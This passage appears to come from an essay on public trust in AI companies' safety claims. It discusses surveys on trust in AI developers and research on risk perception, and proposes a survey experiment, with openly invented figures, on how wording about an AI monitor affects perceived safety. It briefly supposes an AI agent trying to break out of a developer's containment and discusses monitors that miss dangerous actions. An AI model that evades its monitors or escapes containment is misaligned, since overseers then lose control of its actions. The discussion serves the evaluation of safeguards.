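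A small experiment in Verasight's survey suggests that people's opinion of a proposal can depend on who makes it. The firm asked about making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told a random group that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, a gap that could be due to chance with about 845 people in each group. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%, although this comparison involves fewer people. A company's or an auditor's name might similarly affect what people think of a safety claim.

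Research on risk perception gives some idea of how people might respond to the word "new". In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated many hazards. Their ratings fell mainly along two dimensions, how much dread a hazard caused and how unknown it seemed. New hazards seemed more unknown, but dread was more closely related to perceived risk. These studies compared different hazards, such as nuclear power and bicycles, so they can't show how people respond when a company describes the same thing as new or familiar. New safeguards also differ from new hazards, because people may take "new" to mean "improved" when it describes a safeguard.

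None of these studies tested the claim, often made by developers of untested techniques, that a technique is new but made of known parts. Researchers could test it with a fairly simple experiment. They would describe the same AI monitor to four random groups, calling it new, made of known parts, both or neither, and ask each group how safe the monitored system seemed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shares calling the system safe were as follows.

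| Description | Share calling the system safe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| New | 26% |
| Made of known parts | 36% |
| New and made of known parts | 37% |

In this example, "new" lowers the share by 4 points and "known parts" raises it by 6. If the two effects added up, the combined message would produce 32%. The actual 37% would mean that the combination reassures people by 5 points more than the sum of the two effects. Researchers would need about 11,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. That is a large sample for an opinion poll, but it is smaller than Lundgren and Tallberg's and about a fifth of Anthropic's.

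The most useful question to ask people in such an experiment would be whether they think anyone has tested the whole monitor in real use. If many more people said yes after reading that its parts were well known, the message would mislead them even though every word was true. Researchers could then tell some people that nobody has tested the whole monitor, and others that an outside body tested it and found that it misses 10% of dangerous actions. They could also vary who paid the outside body. This would show whether evidence changes people's minds more than wording does.

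### Using products from companies people distrust

Low trust in AI companies hasn't stopped people from using AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees said they regularly used AI at work, while 40% to 48% said they trusted it for work.

If 50% of a country's employees use AI and 45% trust it, at least 5% use it without trusting it. The share could be much larger, because some people who trust AI may not use it. The figures are self-reported, and trust in an AI tool differs from trust in the company that made it.

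Heavy use of an AI model is weak evidence that people accept its developer's safeguards. A developer might argue that people reveal their true opinion by what they do. That would be fair if users chose freely and bore the risk themselves, but many people use AI because their employer expects it or because it saves them time, and a model's worst failures may harm others. A person can sensibly use a chatbot to write emails while doubting that its developer could contain an agent that tried to break out.

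People also separate how good they think AI is from how much of it they want. In Anthropic's survey, 75% said AI was at least as good as humans at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own jobs.

Vigers and Lall report that 46% of AI users trust AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. Experience may make people more trusting, or people who already trust AI may be more willing to try it. Researchers could learn more by following the same people before and after they start using AI. Even if experience builds trust, that trust would be based on what users can see, such as useful answers, rather than on how often a monitor misses a dangerous action, which ordinary users never see.

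### Whether the distrust is a judgement of evidence

Americans' distrust of AI companies is probably mostly part of a general distrust of big technology companies. *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Văn hóa, reports that 69% of Americans in a May poll didn't trust big technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon to act in their customers' interests, and the same share didn't trust AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This match would be a coincidence if people were judging AI developers on their safety evidence. The article also cites a Gallup survey in which the share of Americans with little or no confidence in big technology companies rose from 24% in 2020 to 41% in 2026.

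Stanford HAI reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in any country surveyed, compared with a global average of 54%. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll in which people had little confidence in either political party to manage the technology. People who distrust almost every institution will also distrust AI companies, whatever safeguards those companies have.

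The public also knows little about the details, as most people in the Verasight poll acknowledged. According to Stanford HAI, the public agreed with experts on only 9% of forecasts about what AI will be able to do, and usually expected slower progress when they disagreed. People who underestimate AI models are unlikely to have worked out whether a monitor can keep up with those models.

Defenders of the public's distrust can reply that people don't need technical knowledge to judge a source. If a company would call its model safe whether or not it was, its claim is no evidence of safety. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies check "their own homework", because this has gone badly in other industries. They also note that many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. So people who ask for an independent expert are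 asking for roughly what the specialists recommend.

People also make distinctions that blanket cynicism would not produce. They trust independent experts much more than companies, and many respondents to Verasight's survey declined to take sides in a dispute they hadn't followed. Opinions have also changed over time. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reported in 2019 that Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. In Anthropic's survey in late 2025, they trusted companies slightly less than the federal government. The two surveys used different questions, and the change could reflect a general loss of faith in technology companies, but it still suggests that people's attitudes respond to events.

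News in the summer of 2026 gave people specific reasons to worry about AI. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, The Straits Times reports. A rise that small could be chance, and bad news about AI other than OpenAI's break-in could also have contributed to it.

Both explanations are probably true of different people, and often of the same person. The distrust seems reasonable as a starting point, because companies have an interest in sounding safe and outsiders can rarely check their claims. It is much less useful for judging particular safeguards. A person who disbelieves every developer, like one who believes every developer, cannot tell strong monitors from weak ones and gives companies no reason to pay for better evidence. If trust rose when a developer published a joint miss rate or let an outsider test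 its whole system, and fell when it offered only familiar parts and confident wording, that would be good evidence that people were judging the claim and not just the company.
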